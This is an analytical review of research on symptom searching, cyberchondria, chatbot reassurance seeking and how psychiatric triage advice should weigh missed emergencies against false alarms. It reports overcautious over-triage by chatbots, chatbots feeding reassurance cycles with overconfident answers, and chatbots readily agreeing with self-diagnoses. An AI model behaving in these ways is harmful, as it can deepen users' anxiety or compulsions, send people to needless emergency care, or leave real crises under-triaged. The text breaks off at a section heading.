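Brain tumours accounted for 26% of the mentions in the search results for "headache", but only about one American in 10,000 develops one in a given year. Anyone who read the results as odds would be badly misled. In a survey by the same researchers, 78% of respondents had at some point treated the order of search results as a guide to how likely each illness was, and 24% did so often or always. The search data cover only ten results per symptom, from a search engine of the 2000s, so today's results may look quite different.

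White and Horvitz then examined how people search, using 11 months of logs from users of a Microsoft browser toolbar who had agreed to let the company record the pages they visited. In these logs, 8,732 people searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms, in 11,158 sessions. In 593 of these sessions (5.3%), the person went on to search for a serious illness linked to the symptom or added an alarming word such as "severe". In 831 (7.4%), the person moved on to a common explanation, such as caffeine withdrawal. The remaining 87.3% showed neither change.

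The 5.3% figure is probably too low, because the researchers' program recognised only the illnesses on a fixed list for each symptom. When White and Horvitz checked 250 of the sessions classed as unchanged, they found a serious illness in about 31% of them. Counting these as escalations would raise the total to about 33%. That is probably too high, because in some of these sessions the illness came before the symptom or in the same search, so the person had not moved from the symptom to the illness. Leaving those sessions out gives roughly 20%.

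White and Horvitz acknowledge that they cannot tell from the logs whether anyone became more anxious. Someone who searches for "headache" and then "brain tumour" may be frightened, curious or looking after a relative who has one. The same could be true of the 13.5% of people who searched for the same symptom or condition again in a later session. Cancer made up 65% of the repeated searches for serious illnesses, and some of the people searching presumably had cancer or knew someone who did.

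### More people felt calmer than more anxious

For *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis*, White and Horvitz (2009) surveyed a separate group of 515 Microsoft employees who looked up health information online. Of these, 38.5% said searching had at some time made them more anxious about a possible condition, and 50.3% said it had made them less anxious. The survey asked these as two questions, so the same person could answer yes to both. Only 18 respondents considered themselves hypochondriacs. About two thirds of these 18 had felt more anxious after searching, and about one third had felt less anxious.

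These employees were not typical of the public. About two thirds were men, their average age was 36, and only 10% of those invited took part. But a later survey by Fergus and Dolan found a similar pattern. Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021) report in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* that 31.4% of that survey's participants felt more anxious about their health after searching and 40.7% felt less anxious.

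Later papers have confused White and Horvitz's two samples. Schenkel and colleagues attribute the 11,158 logged sessions to the 515 employees. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it suggests that the researchers could compare what people searched for with how they felt. *Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms* (Eichenberg and Schott, 2019) states that 365 participants blamed their fear on the content of websites. That number comes from a percentage, 70.7%, that applies only to the 198 employees who had become more anxious, so the correct figure is about 140. Schenkel and colleagues also report that 76% of people felt reassured, without mentioning that this figure concerned conditions a health professional had already diagnosed.

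Searching also affected whether people saw a doctor. Of the 515 employees, 122 (24%) said something they read online had led them to make an appointment they would probably not have made otherwise. Of these, 73% learned at the appointment that their worries were not justified. White and Horvitz infer that only one in four of these people had a condition that warranted the visit. That estimate may be too high, because the remaining 27% could include people who stayed worried although nothing was wrong.

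### Two accounts of why people keep searching

Researchers disagree about how searching for symptoms affects people with health anxiety. In Starcevic and Berle's account, anxiety drives people to search, and searching makes them more anxious. Suppose a man's eyelid keeps twitching. He looks it up, reads about motor neurone disease and becomes more frightened. He searches again to settle the question and finds more illnesses to worry about.

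Other researchers regard searching as a safety behaviour, something an anxious person does to feel safe. In this account, the man finds a page that blames tiredness, and he relaxes. When his eyelid twitches again the next day, the doubt returns and he searches again. He has learned that searching brings relief. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. By searching each time, he never finds out that the worry would have passed anyway.

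Starcevic and Berle suggest that people keep searching, even though it makes them feel worse, because they doubt whatever they read and hope the next page will contain the perfect explanation. Schenkel and colleagues found no studies that had tested this idea. They propose instead that searching brings relief just often enough to keep people going, much as occasional wins keep a gambler at a slot machine.

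The two accounts predict different feelings immediately after a search. In a laboratory study by Singh and Brown, which Schenkel and colleagues describe, participants with high health anxiety felt more anxious after 55% of the searches that escalated to a serious illness, the same after 28%, and less anxious after 17%. The proportions were similar for participants with low health anxiety.

Neither account fits these results completely. Alarming searches usually raised anxiety but sometimes lowered it. The figures leave out searches that did not escalate, so they probably overstate how often searching in general makes people feel worse. To test the gambling comparison, researchers would need to follow the same people through many searches and record how they felt after each one. Schenkel and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

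### What a strong correlation leaves open

Most studies measure cyberchondria with the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, a 33-question questionnaire that McElroy and Shevlin published in 2014. It asks, for example, how often a person looks up the same symptoms, and people answer on a five-point scale. Many researchers use a 12-question version from 2019 instead. Powell and Calderon-Smith (2026), in *Trends in the Implementation of the Cyberchondria Severity Scale*, found 117 articles from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 42 used the original, 38 used the 12-question version, and the rest used another version or did not make clear which one they used.

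The full scale has five parts, and Schenkel and colleagues calculated how strongly each one is associated with health anxiety:

| Part of the scale | What it measures | Association with health anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Worry, panic or irritation caused by searching | 0.66 |
| Excessiveness | Repeated searches on the same subject, using many sources | 0.59 |
| Compulsion | Searches that interrupt other activities | 0.46 |
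| Reassurance seeking | Need for reassurance from a doctor about what one has read | 0.44 |
| Mistrust of medical professionals | Trusting one's own research over a doctor's opinion | 0.24 |

Mistrust fits poorly with the other parts, and researchers disagree about whether it belongs in the scale. The 12-question version leaves it out.

Without the mistrust questions, the overall correlation between cyberchondria and health anxiety is 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In their abstract, Schenkel and colleagues attribute this figure to seven studies with 3,069 people, but their analysis included 12 samples with 4,653. The first seven samples in their table add up to 3,069, so they probably forgot to update the abstract after adding five more. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies found almost the same correlation, 0.62.

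The 0.63 also includes a correction for measurement error. Questionnaires are never perfectly reliable, and this makes the correlation between two of them look weaker than the relationship between the things they measure. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first questionnaire × reliability of the second)

The observed correlations between health anxiety and cyberchondria ranged from 0.51 to 0.67, with an average of about 0.59 when weighted by sample size. Reliability was typically about 0.91 for the health anxiety questionnaires and 0.95 for the cyberchondria scale. Correcting for measurement error, by dividing 0.59 by the square root of 0.91 × 0.95, raises the average only to about 0.63, so the relationship is strong either way.

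Part of the correlation arises because the distress questions cover whether searching makes a person anxious, and people who worry about their health are likely to say yes. But this overlap can't explain all of it, because excessiveness, which covers how people search rather than how they feel, has an association of 0.59 with health anxiety.

Even a strong correlation cannot show that searching causes health anxiety. Anxious people may search more, or something else, such as physical symptoms, may cause both. Schenkel and colleagues describe a survey of 992 adults in which people who searched had higher health anxiety than those who did not. But when the researchers considered several psychological problems and physical symptoms together, only the severity of the physical symptoms independently predicted whether a person had searched.

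Yang and Xu's *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life* reviewed 87 studies of cyberchondria published up to October 2025, all of which measured people only once. Such studies can't establish whether the searching or the anxiety came first, so more of them would not settle the question.

### Experiments and follow-up studies

The few experiments suggest that alarming health information can increase anxiety, at least briefly and in some people. Schenkel and colleagues describe one by Norr and colleagues with 52 students. One group read medical web pages that gave frightening explanations for bodily sensations, and the other read general wellness pages. The first group then scored higher on anxiety sensitivity, the tendency to see signs of anxiety, such as a racing heart, as dangerous. The difference appeared only in students who found uncertainty hard to tolerate.

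Participants in an experiment by Baumgartner and Hartmann read about an invented bacterial disease with ordinary symptoms such as stomach pain. Those with high health anxiety worried more about having it, but only if they considered the source trustworthy. This could matter for chatbots, because users tend to judge an answer by how clear and confident it sounds.

Both experiments gave people a text to read, so they do not show what happens when people choose their own searches. Singh and Brown's participants did choose, and about 60% of them had searches that escalated to a serious illness at least once. They were more anxious after these searches than after others. However, participants with high health anxiety were also more likely to escalate. Because the study did not assign people to escalate, their fear may have been a cause of the alarming searches as well as a result.

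TePoel and colleagues provide the best evidence on longer-term effects. They surveyed more than 5,300 people several times, two months apart, and compared each person's answers with that person's own average, which removes stable differences between people. Among the 4,564 people with lower health anxiety, an increase in searching predicted higher anxiety two months later, and an increase in anxiety predicted more searching. Among the 751 people with high health anxiety, neither predicted the other.

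This is reasonable evidence that searching and worry can reinforce each other in people who are not especially anxious. Schenkel and colleagues suggest that in very anxious people, searching may maintain anxiety rather than increase it further. The study provides only weak evidence about this, because small effects are harder to detect in a smaller group and an effect that lasts hours or days could disappear within two months. Still, the result is a reason not to apply findings from the general public to people with severe health anxiety.

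Treatment trials can also help show whether searching makes health anxiety worse. Newby and McElroy tested an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for health anxiety that included exercises to reduce excessive searching. Cyberchondria scores fell by about 1.1 standard deviations more than in a comparison group, and this fall accounted for part of the improvement in health anxiety. But the course also taught other skills, and people may have searched less because they felt better. A trial that changed only how much people search would be stronger evidence.

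### Chatbots and reassurance seeking

Reassurance seeking means repeatedly asking for confirmation that nothing is wrong. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026) describes a cycle in which a threat causes doubt, reassurance brings relief, the certainty fades and the person asks again. A friend may eventually point out that they have already answered the question, but a chatbot can keep answering it at any hour.

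People with OCD report that this happens. Wang cites Barkhuff's study of an online OCD community, where users called chatbots "reassurance robots" and said that asking them had become part of their compulsions. Wang also cites a clinical paper in which Golden and Aboujaoude argue that chatbots can prolong OCD and anxiety disorders by feeding the need for certainty. The first source shows that some people recognise the problem in themselves, and the second gives a plausible explanation. Neither measures how often it happens or whether chatbots made users more ill.

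Wang's own study, a bachelor's thesis from July 2026, tested how the models underlying chatbots reply to people who seek reassurance. Wang collected posts from online forums by searching for phrases such as "tell me it is okay" and "my doctor said but". Wang then checked which posts really sought reassurance and gave a selection of those to two open models (Qwen-3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it) and two closed ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4).

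All four models often replied in ways that could reinforce the cycle. Gemma and Qwen more often gave immediate, very certain reassurance or told the person what to think. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 set limits more often but also frequently invited the person to keep reasoning through the worry with them. The study scored the replies but did not follow anyone who read them, so whether they prolong anxiety is unknown.

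A reply can be medically correct and still encourage more checking. If a healthy man asks once about his twitching eyelid, a chatbot that tells him he can stay at home would rightly score well in an audit. If he has already asked nine times that day, the same answer may prompt him to ask again. A test that uses one message per case can't distinguish these situations.

Chatbots seem to upset people less than search engines. In February 2024, *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (Mendel, 2025) surveyed 281 Americans who had used both for health questions. They reported fewer negative and more positive feelings about the chatbots' answers, although the positive feelings were weak on average. ChatGPT was the only chatbot most of them had used, in versions much older than today's. They were also recalling past use, and may have asked chatbots about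 different problems than they looked up with search engines.

If alarming results drive health anxiety, answers that cause fewer negative feelings should help. But if people keep checking because it brings relief, such answers could strengthen the habit. Mendel asked people how they felt about the answers but did not measure whether they went back for more, so the survey cannot show which explanation is right.

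Human contact may be part of the appeal of looking up symptoms online. In Eichenberg and Schott's survey of 471 users of German-language health forums, people rated contact with experts and with others who had the same problem as the most helpful for easing anxiety. They rated online diagnosis systems, which probably include symptom checkers, much lower. In Mendel's survey, 57% of respondents found language models more human than search engines, so a chatbot might provide some of the comfort that a symptom checker lacks.

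Eichenberg and Schott conclude that online diagnosis systems seemed to make anxiety worse, but they asked only how well each service eased it. A low score shows that people found little relief, which doesn't mean they became more anxious. The published statistics also imply that only 47 people rated these systems. A 2020 experiment on search engines and health apps may offer stronger evidence. Schenkel and colleagues cite it to support the view that looking up symptoms can increase worry.

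### Worry about having a mental disorder

Research on online searching has mostly concerned physical illness. Mueller, Jay and colleagues (2017), in *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, reviewed 32 studies and excluded any that examined mental health. White and Horvitz counted "anxiety", "stress" and "panic attack" as common, harmless explanations in their study of search logs. So a woman who feared she was developing panic disorder could search for a symptom, move on to "panic attack" and be recorded as having found a reassuring answer. Bipolar disorder was on their list of serious illnesses, but depression was on neither list.

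The German survey *Health-Related Internet Use and Cyberchondria in Adolescents* (Jungmann and Dessauer, 2025) covered 159 people aged 14 to 17, of whom 132 had looked up health topics. Twenty of the 132 (15%) mostly searched for mental health problems such as depression and burnout, while 69% mostly searched for pain. After searching, 52% of the 132 felt worried, 37% anxious and 30% relieved (they could choose more than one answer). The results do not show whether those who looked up mental health felt differently from the rest.

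There is indirect evidence that the same pattern occurs with psychological fears. People who score high on cyberchondria also tend to score high on anxiety sensitivity, which is measured partly by fear of losing control of one's mind. Someone who takes racing thoughts as a sign of madness might well look them up for the same reason another person looks up a headache.

Cyberchondria is also linked to OCD symptoms. The correlation was 0.47 among the German adolescents and mostly between about 0.4 and 0.55 in the adult studies that Schenkel and colleagues reviewed. The link may be stronger for some forms of OCD than for others. After controlling for health anxiety and general negative feelings, Norr and colleagues found that cyberchondria was still linked to fears of contamination and of being responsible for harm, but not to unwanted thoughts. A person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a violent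 thought makes them dangerous may therefore have a problem that the cyberchondria scale hardly measures. Research on reassurance seeking in OCD is probably a better guide to such cases than research on health anxiety.

Repeated searching might also take the place of treatment. Schenkel and colleagues describe a study of 462 adults by Mathes and colleagues, in which people who searched more excessively reported using less mental health care. Searching may keep some people from seeing a therapist, but people who can't afford or don't want one may also search more. Since the study measured everyone at a single point in time, it can't separate these explanations.

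Searching for symptoms could be more harmful when people fear a mental disorder than when they fear a physical illness. Worrying about an anxiety disorder produces more anxiety, which can look like further proof of the disorder. Bad sleep and poor concentration, both common in worried people, are also symptoms of depression. A scan can usually rule out a brain tumour, but no single test can rule out depression, so the person has no obvious point at which to stop checking.

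A worry about mental illness is more likely to be right than a worry about a brain tumour, because depression and anxiety disorders are far more common. A man who goes from searching "can't sleep" to searching "depression" may have found the correct explanation, and his greater concern could lead him to treatment he needs. This makes White and Horvitz's idea of an unfounded escalation harder to apply to mental health, since a search history seldom shows whether the concern was justified.

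Self-diagnosis of ADHD or autism may differ again, because some people hope for the diagnosis. A woman who has struggled for years to organise her life might be relieved to read that she has ADHD and disappointed if told she does not. If she keeps asking, she may want confirmation, whereas people with health anxiety usually want reassurance that they are not ill. Studies that measure only fear would miss people like her. The main risk for her may be that a chatbot agrees too readily, especially if she lists only the symptoms that fit.

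## How should a missed emergency be weighed against a false alarm?

Missing an emergency can harm someone in danger, but a false alarm, which is advice to seek emergency care that the person does not need, can also harm someone with health anxiety. When researchers tested 15 chatbots on psychiatric cases, false alarms were much more common than missed emergencies. Whether that balance is good depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm.

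### The cut-off formula

A chatbot can rarely be certain that someone is in an emergency. Suppose the chance is p, a false alarm costs C_over and a missed emergency costs C_under. Sending the person to emergency care has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_over, because the visit may be unnecessary. Not sending them has an average cost of p × C_under. Sending them is therefore better when

p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

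Only the ratio between the two costs matters:

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Send the person if the chance of an emergency is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% |

Doctors have used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer published it in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies it to referrals as well as treatment.

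"Cost" here covers every kind of harm, not just money. Each cost is a difference between two outcomes, as the equations in *The threshold model revisited* show. C_under is how much worse off a person in an emergency is without emergency care than with it. If a suicidal man would be just as safe with an appointment tomorrow as in hospital tonight, C_under is small for him, even though suicide is a terrible outcome. Using the formula therefore requires evidence on how much emergency care helps.

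### Moving the cut-off or telling cases apart

Lowering the cut-off for flagging an emergency reduces missed emergencies but causes more false alarms. A tool can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling emergencies from other cases.

*Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* (2018) compared several questionnaires for people who have harmed themselves, and two of them were not much better than flagging people at random. One flagged 89% of the people who died by suicide within six months, but also 89% of those who did not. Another flagged only 17% of those who died and 9% of the others. The study included only 18 suicides, so the 89% and 17% figures for those who died are rough.

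Language models seem much better at ranking written cases by urgency. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the cases from the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health. They asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what it would recommend. The models included GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. In 95% to 99% of pairings of an emergency with another case, the models gave the emergency the higher probability.

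ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of these emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of this to a cut-off that was too high. When they told GPT-5 mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a miss was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without raising more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off alone would normally increase false alarms, so the instruction probably also made the model's recommendations more consistent with its own estimates.

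This is good evidence that developers can move a model's cut-off. It is weaker evidence about how well models rank real emergencies, because the Mount Sinai test had only four emergency vignettes, none of them psychiatric. On a larger set that included borderline cases, the ranking figure fell to between 88% and 94%.

Yamin and colleagues also found that, without instructions, models differ in how heavily they weigh a miss, and that the weight changes with the amount of reasoning they do. When instructed, the Claude models shifted in the requested direction, but by less than requested. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so when a model puts the chance of an emergency at 2%, the true share may be quite different. A developer therefore can't simply apply the formula to the model's estimate. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off that works best on cases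 that clinicians have already reviewed.

### When emergencies are rare

The symptom checkers of 2015 show how much the base rate of emergencies matters. In results tabulated by Schmieding and colleagues, the checkers had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 75% for emergencies. Suppose 10,000 people used them and 100 had an emergency. The checkers would catch 79 of the 100 but also send about 2,500 of the other 9,900 to emergency care. Only about 3% of the emergency advice would be right, compared with 62% on the vignettes.

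Advice to seek emergency care can be worth following even if only 3% of the people who receive it have an emergency. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, seeking care is worthwhile when the chance of an emergency is above about 2%. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the cut-off is about 9%, and most people who receive this advice would do better to ignore it.

The same method can compare the symptom checkers of 2015 with those of 2020, which missed more emergencies but raised fewer false alarms:

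| Per 10,000 users, 100 of them with an emergency | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 79 | 57 |
| Emergencies missed | 21 | 43 |
| False alarms | 2,485 | 796 |

The 2015 products would catch about 22 more emergencies but raise 1,689 more false alarms, so they are the better choice only if a miss is more than about 77 times as bad as a false alarm. On the audit's vignettes, where a third of the cases were emergencies, that threshold falls to 1.6. An auditor who looked only at the vignettes would almost certainly prefer the 2015 products, while someone running a service for the general public might reasonably choose those from 2020.

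### Psychiatric advice for 1,000 people

The error rates that Weilnhammer and colleagues measured in 15 chatbots allow a similar calculation for psychiatry. The chatbots over-triaged 53.8% of routine cases, 80.4% of cases that needed assessment within a week, and 47.6% of those that needed it within 24 to 48 hours. They missed 5.5% of emergencies. Nobody knows the mix of cases among chatbot users, so the mix below is invented.

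| Care needed | Users | Over-triaged | Sent to emergency care | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 323 | Almost none | – |
| Within a week | 250 | 201 | About 14 | – |
| Within 24 to 48 hours | 120 | 57 | 57 | – |
| Emergency | 30 | – | 28 | 2 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **581** | **About 99** | **2** |

The 14 is an estimate based on the average size of the errors. On cases that needed care within a week, the chatbots were off by an average of 0.86 levels but over-triaged only 80.4% of the cases. The difference implies that about 5.6% of the answers were two levels too high.

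More than half of the 1,000 people would receive advice that was too urgent, usually by only one level. About 71 would go to emergency care unnecessarily, though 57 of them did need to see someone within two days. The chatbots would tell the two people whose emergencies they missed to get an assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

Under the formula's weights, a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 50. The chatbots' emergency advice would cause about 155 units of harm, compared with 970 for sending everyone to emergency care and 1,500 for sending nobody. Chatbots this accurate would be far better than either extreme, but the calculation leaves out the other 510 people whose advice was too urgent.

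The share of emergency advice that is right also depends on how many people have an emergency. It would be about 28% in this group, but would fall to about 4% if 27 of the 30 emergencies among the 1,000 people were routine cases instead.

Some of the over-triage protects nobody, because Weilnhammer and colleagues could correct it by relabelling the chatbots' answers without missing more emergencies. But relabelling would not remove the 71 unnecessary emergency visits, because it can't distinguish between people who received the same answer. The chatbots would have to get better at telling urgent cases from emergencies to reduce those visits safely.

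### What a missed emergency costs

The worst result of a missed psychiatric emergency is a death that immediate care would have prevented. How often that happens is hard to estimate, because clinicians can't reliably predict who will die by suicide. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* (2025) cites analyses in which nearly half of the patients who died by suicide had been rated low risk. Even in a psychiatric emergency department, at most 1.2% of the people flagged by a common suicide questionnaire later died by suicide, according to *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (2022).

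Evidence that hospital care prevents suicide is mixed. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of American veterans' health records. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, those admitted to hospital were less likely to attempt it again over the next 12 months. There was no such difference among patients who had only thought about suicide or whose attempt was two to seven days earlier. If this is right, missing someone who has just attempted suicide does much more harm than missing someone who is thinking about it. However, the study used existing records, so other differences between patients who were admitted and those who were not may explain part of the result.

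*Beyond risk* (2025) argues that admission does not appear to prevent suicide. In the three months after discharge, the suicide rate is about 100 times the global average. This is weak evidence that admission fails, because hospitals admit people who are already at very high risk. *Beyond risk* acknowledges this, and also that admission is still useful in situations such as acute psychosis. Studies of involuntary care have similar problems. According to *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (2025), most found a higher suicide risk afterwards, but a few found a lower risk or no difference. It describes most of the earlier research as methodologically weak.

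None of these studies compares immediate care with care a day or two later, so they don't measure the effect of a chatbot recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours in an emergency. They also focus on suicide, while most of the emergencies the 15 chatbots missed involved people who could no longer eat, drink or keep themselves safe. A two-day delay could be fatal for someone with delirium who is refusing fluids, whether or not psychiatric admission prevents suicide.

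Money gives a partial measure. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) puts the average cost of a non-fatal suicide attempt in the United States at about $28,200 in health care and lost work. Assessing someone after a positive screen costs about $92. The ratio of these figures, about 300 to 1, overstates the financial harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, because care prevents only some attempts. Follow-up phone calls reduce the risk by about 17%, so they would save about $4,800 on average. The $92 also covers only a short visit to a family doctor, and an emergency visit would cost far more. However, these sums leave out deaths and suffering, which make a miss worse.

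In their full model, which included deaths and quality of life, Ross and colleagues found that follow-up calls would be worthwhile if at least 0.8% of the people a screening tool flagged went on to attempt suicide. For a course of therapy, which costs more but works better, the threshold was 1.7%. A tool that led only to a few phone calls could therefore be worthwhile even if it raised more than 100 false alarms for each correct warning. They did not calculate a threshold for emergency care.

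### What a false alarm costs

Most false alarms probably waste some money and a few unpleasant hours in a waiting room. In psychiatry, a false alarm can also lead to detention. The best evidence on this comes from *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), which studied people whom doctors in the county around Pittsburgh had evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. Some doctors admit more readily than others, and which doctor a patient sees is largely a matter of chance, so the paper could estimate the effect of admission on "judgment call" patients, whom some doctors would admit and others would release.

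Admission made these patients worse off on average. It raised the share who died by suicide or overdose within three months from about 1.1% to about 2.1%, and the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. In the quarter after the evaluation, admission reduced earnings by an average of $1,128, or about 19% of what employed patients had earned in the quarter before. More people moved into homeless shelters. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that losing work and housing may explain some of the deaths and charges.

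These results apply to one county with a high rate of hospitalization, and only to patients whom doctors would disagree about hospitalizing. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* reports that such patients made up about 40% of those admitted. People in clearer danger may well benefit from hospitalization.

Most people who go to hospital on a chatbot's advice would go voluntarily, so the Pittsburgh figures don't directly measure the harm of a false alarm. But a chatbot may also advise a worried parent or partner. Friends and family started nearly half of the evaluations in the county, and police took people to hospital once an official had approved the request. A chatbot that tells a mother to call for emergency help could therefore lead to an evaluation that her son can't refuse.

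To see how this risk could enter the formula, suppose that one false alarm in 50 (an invented figure) led to an involuntary admission with the effect measured in Pittsburgh. There would then be one extra death for every 5,000 false alarms. If deaths were the only harm, a miss would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm only if immediate care lowered an emergency patient's risk of death by one percentage point. The studies of hospital care do not establish whether the actual reduction is larger or smaller than that.

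The evaluation itself may also do harm. Emanuel and colleagues used differences between the officials who approve requests to test this, and found no significant effect on suicide, overdose or violent crime. The estimates were very imprecise and were in the direction of harm, so they do not show that an evaluation is harmless. Patients may lose trust in doctors. The paper also cites research in which people who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, although they may also have been more ill.

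Other harms of false alarms are harder to quantify. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that over-triage can make services less efficient and users less trusting, but they did not follow any users to measure either effect. They also did not measure whether needless warnings made anyone more anxious. A false alarm could also harm other patients if it lengthens the wait in a crowded emergency department. Without figures for these effects, a ratio such as 50 to 1 is a judgement.

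### How cautious should the advice be?

The first argument for caution is that death can't be undone. A doctor can also correct a false alarm when the patient arrives, but a missed emergency may go unnoticed until it is too late. Hospitals already accept this reasoning. Yamin and colleagues note that protocols for strokes and severe infections are designed to allow false alarms. There is another reason for caution with a chatbot, which has only the information the user chose to give it.

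One argument against a very low cut-off is that repeated false alarms may lead people to ignore warnings of real emergencies. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, warn of "alarm fatigue" among clinicians who see too many false positives. Chatbot users could react in the same way. Someone who has twice gone to hospital on a chatbot's advice and been sent home may ignore it the third time, when the danger is real.

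The people who choose the cut-off may not bear the consequences of both errors. A company can face a lawsuit over a missed suicide, but patients and hospitals pay for unnecessary visits. Van Gelderen and colleagues describe a similar problem in psychiatry, where some institutions use risk assessments mainly to protect themselves from liability and admit patients who may not benefit. A chatbot's caution may therefore partly reflect its developer's interest in avoiding liability.

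Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different kinds of advice. If a chatbot tells someone to see a doctor this week when they could have waited longer, the error usually does little harm, and the visit may help anyway. Seyedsalehi and Fazel similarly argue that false positives in suicide prediction matter less when being flagged is harmless and the care has other benefits. The case for caution is therefore strong for phone calls, crisis lines and early appointments. It is weaker for emergency departments and weakest for steps that could lead to detention, so each kind of advice needs its own cut-off.

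*Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (2017) found no consensus on an acceptable balance between missed cases and false alarms, and chose minimums of 80% for sensitivity and 50% for specificity on practical grounds. If 1 in 100 people were truly at risk, only about 1.6% of the warnings from a tool that just met both minimums would be correct. That might be enough to justify a phone call, but an emergency visit would be hard to justify unless a miss were more than 60 times as bad as a false alarm.

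### Can one cut-off serve everyone?

A person at risk of suicide and a person with health anxiety may differ both in how likely they are to be having an emergency and in how much harm a false alarm would do them. The formula treats these differences separately. If the chatbot estimates the likelihood of an emergency well, a single cut-off can work for people with different likelihoods, but it can't adjust for how much a false alarm would harm each person.

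Suppose a missed emergency would do 50 units of harm to either of two people. A false alarm does one unit of harm to the first person but four to the second, because it frightens him and sets off weeks of checking. The cut-off for going to hospital is then a 2% chance of an emergency for the first and about 7% for the second. If each has a 4% chance, only the first should go to hospital under the formula.

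The more often someone asks, the more chances they have to receive a false alarm. If each answer had a 5% chance of being a false alarm, and the answers were independent, a person who asked ten times would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure is probably lower, because chatbots usually give the same answer when asked again. When Weilnhammer and colleagues collected three replies to the same message, all three gave the same level of urgency 91% of the time. But anxious people may reword the question or add new symptoms each time, which makes a different answer more likely.

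Clinicians already adjust their cut-offs to the patient. Seyedsalehi and Fazel suggest that a psychiatrist might require a higher risk before admitting someone who has strong support at home. A psychiatrist can check for that support, but a chatbot may have only one message to go on. People with health anxiety also have real emergencies, and some of them are suicidal. If a chatbot raised its cut-off whenever someone seemed anxious, it could dismiss a person with severe panic disorder who has stopped eating. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the emergency in a similar patient.

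Asking another question is often safer than choosing between the two cut-offs. Imagine 100 people who each seem to have a 4% chance of an emergency. The chatbot asks whether they feel able to stay safe tonight, and 18 say no. If the chance of an emergency is 20% in that group and 0.5% among the other 82, both cut-offs lead to the same advice. The 18 should get emergency care whether or not they have health anxiety, and the other 82 should not be sent to hospital. This depends on the chatbot asking and on people answering honestly. The models in *K-Bench* did worst at exploring risk in this way.

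## How should chatbots be tested for psychiatric self-diagnosis?

Researchers should test these chatbots on cases drawn from real people, let the chatbots ask questions, and then follow users for several weeks. Symptom checker audits rarely did any of this. In January 2026, Kopka and Feufel turned ten years of criticism of those audits into a procedure, the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). It is a good basis for testing psychiatric chatbots, but some of its rules could hide the errors that matter most in psychiatry.

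### Textbook cases and real cases

Clinicians who already knew the diagnosis wrote most audit vignettes, so the cases are unusually clear. Some include examination findings that a person at home wouldn't have. Others describe complaints that few people would look up, such as recurrent mouth ulcers, which are easy to recognise after the first time.

In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) tested whether real cases give different results. They collected 8,794 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and sampled them at random until they had 45 suitable cases. They used quotas to keep the mix of complaints close to what people had entered into a symptom checker in an earlier study. The table compares triage accuracy on these cases and on the 45 vignettes from the first audit.

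| Who or what gave the answer | Vignettes from the first audit | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| 12 symptom checkers | 48.9% | 67.8% |
| Five language models from 2023 | 57.8% | 67.6% |

The rise for symptom checkers is probably overstated. Two people entered each real case, and the researchers counted the advice as correct if either person received the right answer, whereas only one person had entered the older vignettes. The language models received both sets in the same way, so their results are easier to compare. The models did better overall on the real cases but recognised an even smaller share of the self-care cases (6%, down from 19%).

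The choice of cases also changed which products ranked highest. Adjusting for cases that some products could not process moved Drugs.com from first place to seventh and Healthwise from fifth to joint first.

Few real cases are emergencies. The published percentages imply that only two of the 45 cases were. A realistic mix is right for measuring false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about missed emergencies. The quotas also had no category for mental health, and the researchers left out posts with too little detail to judge. A person in crisis might well write a message like that, and a chatbot should respond by asking questions.

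### Cases that someone had already triaged wrongly

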